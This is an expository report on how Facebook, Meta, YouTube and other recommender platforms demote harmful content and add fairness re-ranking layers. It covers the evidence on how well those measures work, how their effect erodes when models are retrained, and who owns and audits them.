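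After the change, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists. Users' activity on Facebook was unaffected. This is the best evidence in the leaked documents that changing the base formula can serve the public with little harm to the platform. But Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of the reductions, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. For instance, comments of a single character, which had been worth 15 likes, stopped counting. Some of the benefit may have come from those changes.

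The small loss is plausible because angry reactions were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions made up less than 2% of the points from these three sources. They mattered mainly on the minority of posts that received many of them.

Facebook was slow to make the change. Employees proposed reducing the weight in July 2019 and again later that year, but managers were reluctant to value some emotions above others. One employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes, and a lower weight affects those posts too. In April 2019 the company had already introduced a demotion for posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so for more than a year one part of the system could add points for anger while another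 took them away. It is unclear from the documents how widely Facebook used this demotion or how well it worked.

### Civic and health posts

In spring 2020 Facebook made a similar change for posts about civic matters and health. Its data scientists had traced part of the spread of false content to downstream MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that the company made the change after early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for these two subjects helped to limit false content. A document in the index by Cameron and colleagues announces the launch as "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health".

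Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. Facebook was already making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but did not want to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was hard to meet. MSI counted comments and reshares, and downstream MSI promoted posts that were likely to produce them. Removing downstream MSI would therefore tend to lower MSI, the measure by which Zuckerberg judged the proposal, even if users were no worse off. To learn the real effect of a change like this, an operator needs a measure that the old formula did not directly maximize, such as the number of people who return to the service or their survey answers.

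In August 2021 Facebook announced it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

A change in the formula can also affect what people post. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the 2018 algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. A demotion that catches only some negative posts leaves most of the incentive to write them in place. Facebook denied responsibility for the wider political effects. Its spokesman Andy Stone said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

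Staff also proposed demoting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. This rule requires no judgement about whether a post is true. Haugen told reporters that Facebook rejected it because it would have reduced the amount of content in the feed. Osborne said the company did use it, but only in rare cases, because it affects harmless posts as well as misinformation.

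### The failure of 2021–22

A demotion can fail, whatever its strength, because the system doesn't apply it. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) reports that the system was distributing posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation instead of suppressing them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

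The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times. The engineers could not find the cause until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. The fault, a software bug, had been present since 2019 but had no noticeable effect for two years. An internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks.

Osborne confirmed the bug but said it had caused "small, temporary increases" on five occasions and had no meaningful long-term effect. According to TechHQ, he also said the press report had "vastly overstated" the problem. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a large share of the feed can be at risk even if views of harmful content increase only slightly.

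The 30% figure also gives a rough idea of the demotion's normal strength. If the bug switched the demotion off completely for those accounts, they got 1.3 times as many views without the demotion as with it, so it normally removed about 23% of their views. If the bug affected only some of their posts, the demotion must normally have removed more than that.

A platform can detect such a failure by leaving the demotion off for a small random group of users. While the demotion works, that group sees more suspect posts than everyone else, so if the difference disappears, the demotion has stopped working. Facebook ran an experiment that turned off safety measures for some users, and they saw more misinformation. But a platform that does this knowingly exposes those users to more harmful content.

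### An outside measurement

Outsiders can't see Facebook's scores, but they can see how people respond to public posts. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent and colleagues (2022) looked for drops in engagement (likes and other reactions, comments and shares) when Facebook's "repeat offender" rule should have applied. Under the rule at the time, an account with two false posts in 90 days became a repeat offender, and Facebook could reduce its distribution.

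They first searched for groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's notice of reduced distribution. In the median group, engagement per post fell 16% from the 30 days before the notice to the 30 days after. They then used fact-checkers' records to identify 138 groups that had shared at least two false links within 90 days. In those periods, the median group's engagement per post was 31% lower than at other times.

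The fall was larger for websites. Among 275 sites with widely shared false articles, median engagement per article was 505 when the rule should have applied and 1,133 otherwise. The typical site's engagement fell by 41% in this group and by 47% in a second set of 168 mostly smaller sites.

These results are good evidence that the demotion was real and had a noticeable effect. They don't show how much Facebook cut the scores, because halving a score can remove almost all of a post's audience or none of it, depending on the competing posts. The researchers also had to guess when Facebook was applying the rule, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. But the effect may have looked larger than it was if a group received its notice after an unusually popular false post, because some of the fall would then have happened anyway.

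Total engagement with the groups showed no downward trend during 2021. The groups did not post significantly less after the notice, and the median share of their links that led to unreliable websites stayed at 10%. One likely reason the demotion had no lasting effect is that it was temporary. It lapsed once a group no longer had two false posts within 90 days, and an administrator could end it sooner by deleting the offending post. Total engagement with the websites rose until mid-2020 and then fell, but the fall can't be attributed to Facebook's demotion because the same happened on Twitter, which had no such arrangement with fact-checkers.

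Vincent and colleagues recommend counting false posts over longer periods, for example four in 360 days as well as two in 90, and treating a deleted post as half an offence. Both changes would make the demotion more effective without increasing its strength.

### What Meta dropped

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States and stop demoting posts there based on fact-checkers' ratings. It also planned to drop most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and to require more confidence for the rest.

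Meta had already been shortening its public list of demotions. According to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Meta removed the guideline on untrusted news publishers in March 2023 and the one on borderline content that October. In July 2025 it removed fourteen more, including those on sensational health claims, "suspicious virality" and repeat violators of its policies. As of August 2026, the log had no later entry.

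Some posts may still rank lower than others after Meta removes the guideline that demoted them. Meta says it takes "a personalized ranking approach" to borderline content, which suggests that the effect now depends on the user. This might resemble what X did when it replaced a fixed multiplier with an input to its model, but Meta doesn't explain how the approach works. Outsiders can no longer look up a fixed rule for borderline posts and test whether the company applies it. The log can also lag behind changes, as in October 2024, when Meta added that it had not used its demotion of fake accounts since 2022.

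### Satisfaction in YouTube's model

YouTube changed what its model predicts as well as demoting individual videos. Its early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, but people often click on a video because of a misleading title and leave after a few seconds. So in 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%.

People can also spend hours on videos and regret it later. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer a survey for every video, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict the missing ones. It checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data, but this can't show whether the model is right about people who never answer surveys.

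The predicted survey answer works like another output of a multi-goal model, alongside the predicted chance of a like or a share. In 2025 Todd Beaupré, who works on YouTube's recommendations, still described satisfaction surveys as part of the system, according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube doesn't publish how much weight the surveys have.

A better measure of satisfaction helps users, but it doesn't capture everyone else's interests. YouTube points out that people may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. Surveying those viewers wouldn't lead the model to recommend the video less, so YouTube added a demotion based on other people's judgement.

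### The 2019 reduction in borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the site's rules. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and users could still find them through search or subscriptions. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content and began with a small set of videos in the United States.

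According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each evaluated video gets up to nine opinions from outside evaluators, who follow public guidelines. Doctors assess videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to apply the same standards to videos that nobody has rated. If the model classifies a video as borderline, the recommender demotes it.

YouTube has published the results of the demotion but not its size. In June 2019, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time from recommendations of this content had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. By December, after more than 30 changes, the drop was 70%, comparing a 28-day average from September and October with the level in January, when YouTube first took action. YouTube says it had extended the changes well beyond the United States by March 2021.

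The 70% figure covers only recommendations from channels the user did not subscribe to, so someone who followed a conspiracy channel could keep receiving its videos without affecting the result. The figure also depends on how YouTube decides what is borderline. If it uses the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the result, any borderline video the classifier misses is neither demoted nor counted.

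In 2021 YouTube said that borderline content recommended by its system accounted for "significantly below 1%" of consumption, and that its goal was to keep this below 0.5% of all views. Such a target avoids the main weakness of Facebook's fixed percentages, because if a 90% cut leaves too many views, the company can see that it has missed the target and strengthen the demotion. But the company still needs someone who wasn't involved in training the classifier to check a sample of the videos it labels harmless.

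The companies disagree about whether such demotions lose engagement. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it gets to being prohibited, wherever Facebook draws the line. YouTube reports no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos earlier, watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months. Both could be right about their own services, because an outrageous post can attract many comments without holding anyone's attention for long.

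### The audit by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested the company's claims from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube recommended watching next. They kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which totaled more than 8 million recommendations.

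A classifier then used each video's title, description, transcript and comments to estimate how likely the video was to promote a conspiracy theory. On 340 videos the researchers labelled by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos. The researchers adjusted their estimates for false alarms but not for conspiratorial videos the classifier missed.

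At the end of 2018, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June, about when YouTube announced a 50% reduction. The audit's results up to that point broadly support the company's claim.

When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share reached its low in May 2019 and then rose again. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube first announced its measures. The weighted share is closer to what viewers experienced, because more people see the recommendations beside popular videos.

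Much of this came from changes in which channels YouTube recommended. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. YouTube seems to have almost stopped recommending some channels while trusting others that posted both ordinary videos and conspiracy theories. The researchers also suggest that creators may have learned to avoid the demotion, or that YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with automatic ones or relaxed its criteria because engagement fell. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

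Some of the rebound may also come from their classifier. Comments made up 52% of the weight in its classifications, so it could label a sober documentary about UFOs as conspiratorial if viewers wrote about aliens and cover-ups. That could have inflated the figures for mainstream channels in particular.

The 40% and 70% reductions measure different things, so they don't conflict. YouTube measured watch time across its US service for videos it considered borderline. The audit measured the share of recommendations that a different classifier classified as conspiratorial, starting from news channels and without a user's viewing history. It therefore can't show what happened to people who already watched such videos, and who probably saw more of them. It does show that a demotion's effect can shrink within a year of being introduced, even while the policy officially remains in force.

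### YouTube in 2026

YouTube's published approach has changed little since then. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's code on disinformation, YouTube still lists curbing the spread of harmful misinformation among its methods, and still uses evaluators' ratings to train its recommender. It reported no new measures on safe design or the transparency of its recommendations, and planned none for the following six months.

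According to that report, YouTube removed 2,789 videos in the European Union under its misinformation policies, and 367 of them had no views. These figures don't cover the borderline videos that YouTube leaves online, so they can't show whether it has reached its 0.5% goal.

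## Keeping the goal in force when the model is retrained

Platforms regularly retrain their base models on fresh interaction logs. Under a re-ranking layer, those logs record lists that the layer has already changed. A bonus that meets its target today may therefore miss it after the next retraining, for one of three reasons:

- The new model's scores are on a different scale, so a fixed bonus is now too small or too large.
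- Users ignored the promoted items, so the new model scores these items lower.
- Users liked the promoted items, so the new model scores them higher and the layer has less to do.

Erosion is the loss of a re-ranking layer's effect as the base model under it changes. The two-user example, in which a bonus of 0.16 gives small sellers two of the six slots, is sensitive to fairly small changes:

| Change after retraining | Small sellers' slots without the layer | Slots with a bonus of 0.16 | Bonus needed for two slots |
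|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| All scores × 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.225 to 0.27 |
| All scores × 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Small sellers' scores − 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Small sellers' scores + 0.03 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 to 0.15 |

### A fixed bonus on a new scale

When all scores rise by 50%, user 1's two small-seller items score 0.72 and 0.60 before the bonus and 0.88 and 0.76 after it. The large sellers' items score 0.90, 0.83 and 0.75, so only one small-seller item reaches the top three. User 2's list still has none. Small sellers lose half their slots, although the new model ranks the items in the same order as the old one.

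The opposite error loses more clicks. If all scores shrink by a third, the same bonus gives small sellers four slots, and the platform loses 0.56 expected clicks instead of 0.17.

The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Liu and Burke needed very different bonus settings for two base models on the same data. Airbnb's search results often changed when the team retrained a model on identical data, and Facebook's demotions failed on posts whose scores had no upper limit. Li, Feng and colleagues list the base model's score distribution among the limits on a re-ranker. None of these sources reports how much of one re-ranking layer's effect was lost to changes in score scale alone over a series of retrainings.

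This is the easiest of the three problems to prevent. An operator can calibrate the scores so that they mean the same thing from one model to the next, or use quotas, which don't depend on the size of the scores. An operator can also rescale each user's scores to run from 0 to 1, but then a user whose best item has a 60% chance of a click looks the same as one whose best item has a 6% chance, which is a problem for a goal that covers many lists.

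### Promoted items that users ignore

An ignored recommendation is harmful only when the log is misleading about the item. If an item has a 40% chance of a click and users click on it 40% of the time, a model that predicts clicks learns the right score, no matter how many people ignored it.

One cause is bad luck. An item with a 40% chance of a click has a 22% chance of getting none in its first three appearances. If the new model then scores it near zero, a bonus of 0.16 can't get it shown again, so the platform collects no more data that could correct the mistake.

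Ignoring position in retraining can also undo the bonus's effect. In the two-user example, the bonus gives third place on user 1's list to the small-seller item with a 40% chance of a click. If users look at third place half as often as first, the item's logged click rate is 20%. A model that ignores position learns a score of 0.20, and the bonus raises this only to 0.36, too low for the item to keep its place.

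The layer also shows items to people who are less likely to want them. Suppose shoppers like user 1 click on a mug 48% of the time and shoppers like user 2 click on it 10% of the time. If the layer shows the mug equally often to both groups, the mug's average click rate is 29%. A model that uses an item's past click rate as an input may then lower the mug's score for everyone, including the shoppers who like it.

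Many research models learn from logs that record only what users chose, and may treat all other items as unwanted, even those users never saw. In *LTP-MMF*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects a fairness layer over time. They simulated 100 rounds of recommendations to 512 users, with a layer that always found the best compromise between predicted clicks and exposure for the worst-off provider. After each round, the model learned from the simulated clicks.

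Even with this ideal layer, the worst-off provider's exposure depended strongly on list length. When lists were short, users did not see most items from small providers, so the model treated those items as unwanted and was less likely to recommend them in the next round. Longer lists reduced the problem because users saw more of the catalogue.

The proposed remedy adds a margin for uncertainty to each item's score. Items with little data get a larger margin, so the system sometimes shows them and learns whether people want them. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Unlike a permanent bonus, it doesn't keep promoting an item that users have had a fair chance to reject.

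In further simulations, Xu and colleagues compared this method with P-MMF, the earlier re-ranker that adjusts prices as users arrive. The table shows the results on three of the datasets with five items per list. The fairness columns give the worst-off provider's slots as a share of its maximum.

| Data | Click rate, P-MMF | Click rate, LTP-MMF | Fairness, P-MMF | Fairness, LTP-MMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
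| Yelp | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.386 |
| Amazon beauty products | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.468 |
| Amazon baby products | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.534 |

Exploration brings a large gain on Yelp but almost none on baby products, so an operator can't assume it will help every platform much. With 20 items per list on Yelp, P-MMF served the worst-off provider better (0.390 against 0.327), though at a lower click rate.

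On data from Steam, the method did worse than a version without the margin for the first 25 rounds, but better in both clicks and fairness afterwards. A short live test might therefore lead a team to reject it. Too large a margin also hurt results, because the system gave too many slots to items it had little data on.

Xu and colleagues also varied how often the model was retrained, from every 64 users served to every 1,024. More frequent retraining made recommendations more accurate but less fair, because the layer had fewer users over whom to balance exposure before it started again. Retraining every 512 users gave the best compromise. An operator who starts retraining more often should therefore check whether the layer's record of exposure resets with each new model, and carry it over if it does.

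These simulations test what happens to items that the system rarely shows. They are weaker evidence about items that the layer promotes and users then reject, because they don't measure the two groups of items separately.

### Starting before the log is skewed

A short correction may do little if the log reflects years of favouring the same providers. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platform where everyone agrees on which creators are better. At each step, the system recommends one creator to each user, who follows that creator only if the creator is better than everyone the user already follows.

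The method uses each user's first two recommendations to compare creators. It shows every ordered pair of creators to the same number of users, so as many see A then B as see B then A. With three creators and six users, the best creator gets four followers, the second gets three and the worst gets two. The creators therefore start with follower counts in the right order, and the platform can then return to its ordinary recommender.

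In simulations with 20,000 random starts, every creator had at least an 80% chance of ending with a rank no lower than their quality deserved when the comparisons were used. Without them, the lowest chance for any creator was 57% or 58%, depending on the recommender. In tests on MovieLens data, the benefit was smaller when the log was already more biased. The method differs from a re-ranking bonus, and real users rarely agree about quality as completely as the simulated ones did. Still, the result is a reason to introduce a provider goal early, while the log is small.

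### Promoted items that users like

Promotion can also train the base model itself to recommend the favoured group. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) looked for this effect in music. They had interviewed nine artists, who agreed that platforms should promote women's music. Some advised doing so gradually, so that listeners wouldn't object and leave.

The experiment used the listening records of about 112,000 users of the music site Last.fm. Female artists made up 25.4% of a standard base model's top-ten recommendations, almost exactly their share of what people already played. But the highest-ranked woman was in about eighth place on average, while the highest-ranked man was usually first or second.

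The re-ranking layer moved every male artist down by a fixed number of places. With a shift of seven, a man in first place drops to the same position as a woman in eighth. The rule uses positions, so changes in the scale of the scores don't affect it. The researchers then added the top ten artists to each user's history, retrained the model and repeated the process 20 times.

The layer moved fewer artists as the rounds went on, because the base model had begun to rank women higher. With a shift of seven places, women's share of recommendations rose almost two percentage points above their original share of listening, and NDCG was 4.9% lower on average than without the layer. With a shift of 20, the share rose by more than six points and NDCG was 15.0% lower.

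This is the clearest evidence of reinforcement, but the design of the simulation made reinforcement likely. Every user listened to all ten recommended artists, so each promotion produced a positive example. The experiment shows that a base model can learn from a layer's promotions, but not how many promotions real listeners would accept.

*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) made the listeners more varied. In one version, users considered the artists from the top down, with a 50% chance of playing each one and a 30% chance of stopping after it. Such a user plays about 1.6 of the ten artists on average. In another version, users were also 10% more likely to play men. The researchers tested two base models and four re-ranking rules over five rounds of retraining.

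The choice of re-ranking rule affected women's exposure much more than the listeners' behaviour did, and exposure changed little over the five rounds. Moving men down seven places helped most. FA*IR, whose quotas can be well below the target share, helped least, even less than moving a single woman to first place.

One base model gave stable results, but results from the other, trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, varied from round to round without a clear trend. The researchers could not tell whether the new data or chance in training caused the variation, because they had not repeated the simulation. An operator who sees exposure drop after one retraining cannot tell which of the two is the cause either.

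In the later study, the re-ranking rules kept most of their effect, which is mildly reassuring about erosion. But the study measured only the final lists, so we can't tell whether the base model had learned to rank women higher or the re-ranking layer was still producing the whole effect. Five rounds is also a small number for a platform that retrains every day.

Data from real listeners don't settle the question. In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer examined 28 days of listening by 200,000 Spotify subscribers in the United States. People who heard more women in recommended playlists also played more women when they chose music themselves. In their 2024 paper, Ferraro and colleagues cite this as an effect of the recommendations. However, the study was not an experiment, and it measured both kinds of listening over the same 28 days. The correlation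 could also arise because listeners who already like female artists play more of them and are recommended more of them.

### A constraint that holds while the gap grows

A layer can meet its target after every update and still not achieve the target's purpose. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. The system recommended 20 people at a time, and new connections affected later recommendations. At the start, majority members had about 30% more connections than minority members.

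Without a fairness rule, the majority got 75.5% of the exposure. After 2,500 steps, its members had about 60% more connections than minority members. The researchers then required equal average exposure for members of both groups. The majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, close to its share of the population, so the rule would have looked successful in a monthly report. But the gap in connections kept growing, though more slowly, and the rule gave each minority member only about two extra connections on average.

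Equal exposure did not stop the gap between the groups from widening, because people were more likely to connect with majority members once they saw them, and majority members asked for recommendations more often. A stricter rule, which equalized the expected number of new connections from being recommended, fixed the first problem but not the second. It gave minority members 2.6 extra connections on average, but the gap still widened.

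The researchers also analysed a simpler model in which each new member makes one connection, and well-connected people are more likely to appear as suggestions. In one example, 35% of members belong to the minority, and people accept suggestions from their own group 70% of the time and from the other group 30% of the time. The minority's share of all connections eventually settles at 32.2% without a fairness rule and 33.3% with equal exposure, both below its 35% share of members.

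In the main simulation, the scoring formula stayed fixed and only its inputs changed, such as the number of connections each person had. The simulation therefore didn't test retraining, but a retrained model would learn from the same unequal network. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) argues more generally that a correction at one moment may fail because the feedback that caused the inequality is still there. It recommends optimizing fairness over a period instead of enforcing it at every step. For a shop, this means tracking small sellers' sales and survival as well as their slots.

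### No published measurement of erosion

All the experiments above that follow a fairness intervention over repeated rounds are simulations. No platform appears to have published how much a re-ranking layer's effect weakened over a series of retrainings.

There is also little research on the wider problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias with repeated model updates, in simulations or on live users. Of these, 17 changed the model's training and only three changed its output. More than half of the 24, including most of the live tests, measured only performance, such as click rates. Such tests don't show whether a platform's fairness goal still holds after retraining.

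The closest published measurement comes from Pinterest, whose home feed has a layer that keeps similar images apart. sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026) dates its main diversity method to 2021. When the company removed the diversity component, users saved more images on the first day but fewer by the second week. Sessions also became shorter.

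This test shows that the layer was still useful, and that a one-day experiment would have led Pinterest to remove it. It doesn't measure erosion, which would require repeating the test after successive retrainings and comparing the results. Any platform that already runs removal tests could do this with little extra work.

### Logging the base model's own ranking

An ordinary log records that a mug was in third place and got no click, but not that the base model had ranked it fifth. For each request, an operator should therefore store the candidate set, the base model's scores and ranking, the bonus the layer applied, and the final list. The operator can then count how many slots small sellers would have had without the layer, and see whether that number rises or falls from one model to the next.

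The same record helps correct the training data for position, as Wang and Joachims do, and Nandy and colleagues as well. In the third-place example, dividing the logged click rate of 20% by the 50% chance of being seen gives the true click rate of 40%.

This correction requires the log to include cases in which an item appeared without promotion, so the layer can't promote it every time. The operator can create these cases by switching the bonus off at random for a small share of requests, such as 5%, and recording that probability. In those requests, only users for whom the base model ranked the item highly see it, so the operator can also check whether promotion to less interested users has lowered its average click rate.

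### A group of users without the layer

As with a demotion, an operator can measure the layer's effect by leaving it off for a random group of users. But if these users share the base model with everyone else, the layer still affects their recommendations, because the model has learned from other users' clicks on promoted items.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem in a field experiment on a large recommender that showed one group more recent content. That group's clicks became training data for the other group's algorithm, which biased the estimated effect. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) formalizes the cause, which is that a model trained on both groups' data differs from the model that either group's data would have produced alone.

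Suppose small sellers get 33% of slots among users with the re-ranking layer, 20% among users who share the base model but don't have the layer, and 10% among users whose separate model learns only from their own clicks. The layer then adds 13 percentage points directly and another 10 through its influence on the training data. An operator who compared only the first two groups would miss almost half of the benefit. As the base model learns to favour small sellers, the layer has less left to add, so the gap between those two groups may shrink and the operator may mistake this for a declining benefit.

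A separate model is expensive, and it learns from less data, which can make it less accurate for reasons unrelated to the layer. *BAFF* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, uses a separate model only temporarily. A reference model first serves all traffic for two days, and engineers remove other models' logs from its training data. Several models then produce mixed data for two days, after which the experiment splits traffic five ways for three days. The researchers kept these periods short to limit the risk to the business. Three days may be enough to test advertising bids, but a test that short could have missed the reversal Pinterest saw in its second week.

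A platform can combine the two designs. A small permanent group that shares the model gives an early warning if the layer stops working, and a separate model, run once or twice a year, shows what the layer has done to the base model.

### Resetting the bonus and tracking its size

The operator should retune the bonus before releasing a new model. They can run the model on a stored sample of recent requests and raise or lower the bonus until small sellers reach their target. This takes little computation.

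Some platforms adjust ranking weights continuously. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018) describes a system for LinkedIn's feed that tries different settings on live traffic, recalculates the results every hour and favours the settings that do best. It still tries some settings at random, because the search could otherwise settle on a value that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

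Automatic adjustment keeps exposure on target, but it can hide a decline in the base model's scores for small sellers. If those scores fall by 0.03 in the two-user example, a system that raises the bonus from 0.16 to 0.19 still gives small sellers two slots, so a report on slots would show no change. If the scores fall at every retraining, the layer will need a larger bonus each time to reach the same result.

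The operator should therefore plot the bonus on the same chart as the slots. To remove the effect of changes in scale, they can divide the bonus by the average score of the last item that would make each list without the layer. In the example, those items score 0.50 and 0.28, so the average is 0.39 and the ratio is 0.16 / 0.39 = 0.41. If all scores rise by half, the bonus must rise to 0.24 and the ratio stays at 0.41. If only small sellers' scores fall and the bonus rises to 0.19, the ratio increases to 0.49.

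The ratio may rise because users have lost interest in small sellers or because the model has learned to underrate them. Clicks on promoted items can help distinguish the two. After the fall of 0.03, the model predicts 0.45 + 0.37 = 0.82 clicks on user 1's two small-seller items. If a large sample of similar lists still gets an average of 0.88, the model is wrong and its training data need correcting. If clicks have fallen to 0.82, meeting the goal now loses more clicks than before, and the platform has to decide whether to accept that loss.

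### What joint training solves and what it hides

In joint training, each new model learns its scores and the stakeholder goal together, so there is no separate bonus to go out of date when the scale of the scores changes. This is an advantage for a team that retrains often and has nobody to check a re-ranking layer each time.

A fixed λ can still go out of date. Suppose the first term in the objective L(clicks) + λ · L(goal) sums the penalties for all logged clicks, and the second is a single gap in exposure. If the log doubles, the first term roughly doubles, and the same λ gives the goal about half its former influence. Li, Feng and colleagues note that a new architecture may also require repeating the optimization. With either approach, the operator therefore has to check exposure after each retraining.

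Joint training doesn't correct the bias in the log either, because a jointly trained model also determines what users see and then learns from their responses. It can treat items as unwanted when users never saw them or overlooked them because they were low in the list. Some joint methods, such as Multi-FR, also take their exposure targets from the log, so those targets may drift.

These problems are harder to see in a jointly trained model because it doesn't produce a ranking without the goal to compare with its final lists. If small sellers keep a third of the slots, the operator can't tell whether users have come to like them or the fairness penalty is keeping them there. Learned multipliers give some indication, since a rising multiplier means much the same as a rising bonus. With a fixed λ, the operator has to train a second model on the same log with λ set to 0 and compare the two.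 That comparison is worth making before any decision to weaken or remove the goal.

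## Deciding who owns the goal and how it can be audited

Retuning a bonus takes less computation than training a comparison model, but neither happens unless someone is responsible for it. At large companies, the team that builds the ranking model is often not the one that looks after a stakeholder goal. This separation helps explain why platforms add re-ranking layers, and it affects how well the goal survives and how much an outsider can find out about it.

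### Why a layer suits a large company

In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies. All of them had colleagues on a fairness or "responsible AI" team, but that team usually joined a project only after the model had gone into live testing. Most of the interviewees could choose whether to follow its advice. One said they would normally just remove a feature if asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. All 11 spent at most 10% of their time on fairness.

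By that stage, retraining on a new objective means reopening a finished project, whereas a re-ranking layer can go on top of it. Nandy and colleagues add that engineers can update a layer between retrainings. In their method for LinkedIn, one number sets its strength:

new score = α · corrected score + (1 − α) · original score

Setting α to 0 restores the original ranking at once. A platform can also quickly revert from a jointly trained model to an older one, but it loses every other improvement made since.

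Fear of side effects is another reason. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 companies and surveyed 267 more. Several teams made many local "band-aid" fixes instead of fixing the root cause, because deeper changes could alter a product in ways users disliked. The local fixes had side effects too. For example, censoring certain outputs sometimes harmed other groups of users.

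These practitioners worked on many kinds of software, including chatbots and image captioning. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried adding training data, the most common remedy. Adding data is harder for a recommender, because its data depend on what it has already shown. Neither study counted how often platforms re-rank and how often they retrain.

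### Who chooses the goal

Someone still has to decide what a separate layer should achieve. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) reports interviews with 15 Spotify practitioners who used a decision tree to pick a fairness measure. One wanted to know whether recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries, but was unsure whether to measure the effect on listeners or on artists. Another chose the path closest to existing business terms because it would be easier to get a product manager's support. A third thought product managers should take part in such decisions, but had seen individual engineers make them at a previous employer.

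An engineer can then settle a difficult question without anyone noticing. Smith also studied Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Staff there disagreed about what the site should promote. Some of the loans that help borrowers most are also risky, and if borrowers don't repay, lenders have less money to lend again. One employee rejected the idea that impact and safety conflict, because a lender who gets $25 back can use it to help someone else. A bonus for high-impact loans or a penalty in the training objective would put one side of this argument into effect.

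The decision therefore needs a named owner with authority over the trade-off, who may well be a product manager. It also needs a written record of the target, the groups it covers and the loss of clicks the company will accept. Half of the people Yan and colleagues interviewed had trouble reusing their company's earlier fairness measures because the documentation was poor.

### When a correction blocks improvement

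Dividing the work between teams can make the base model harder to improve. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A team that needs a model for a slightly different task trains a small correction to an existing model's output. Other teams may build further corrections on top of that one. Each correction is fitted to the errors of the model below it, so removing those errors can make the whole system worse.

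In the two-user example, suppose the base model scores every small seller's item 0.03 too low, and the layer's team has compensated with a bonus of 0.19. Small sellers get their two slots, and the lists yield 2.66 expected clicks. If the model team then corrects the error but the bonus stays at 0.19, small sellers get a third slot, in user 2's list, and expected clicks fall to 2.48. In a live test, the more accurate model seems to lose 7% of clicks, so its developers may abandon it. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". Cutting the bonus to 0.16 would restore the 2.66 clicks, but the model team may not control the bonus or even know that it exists.

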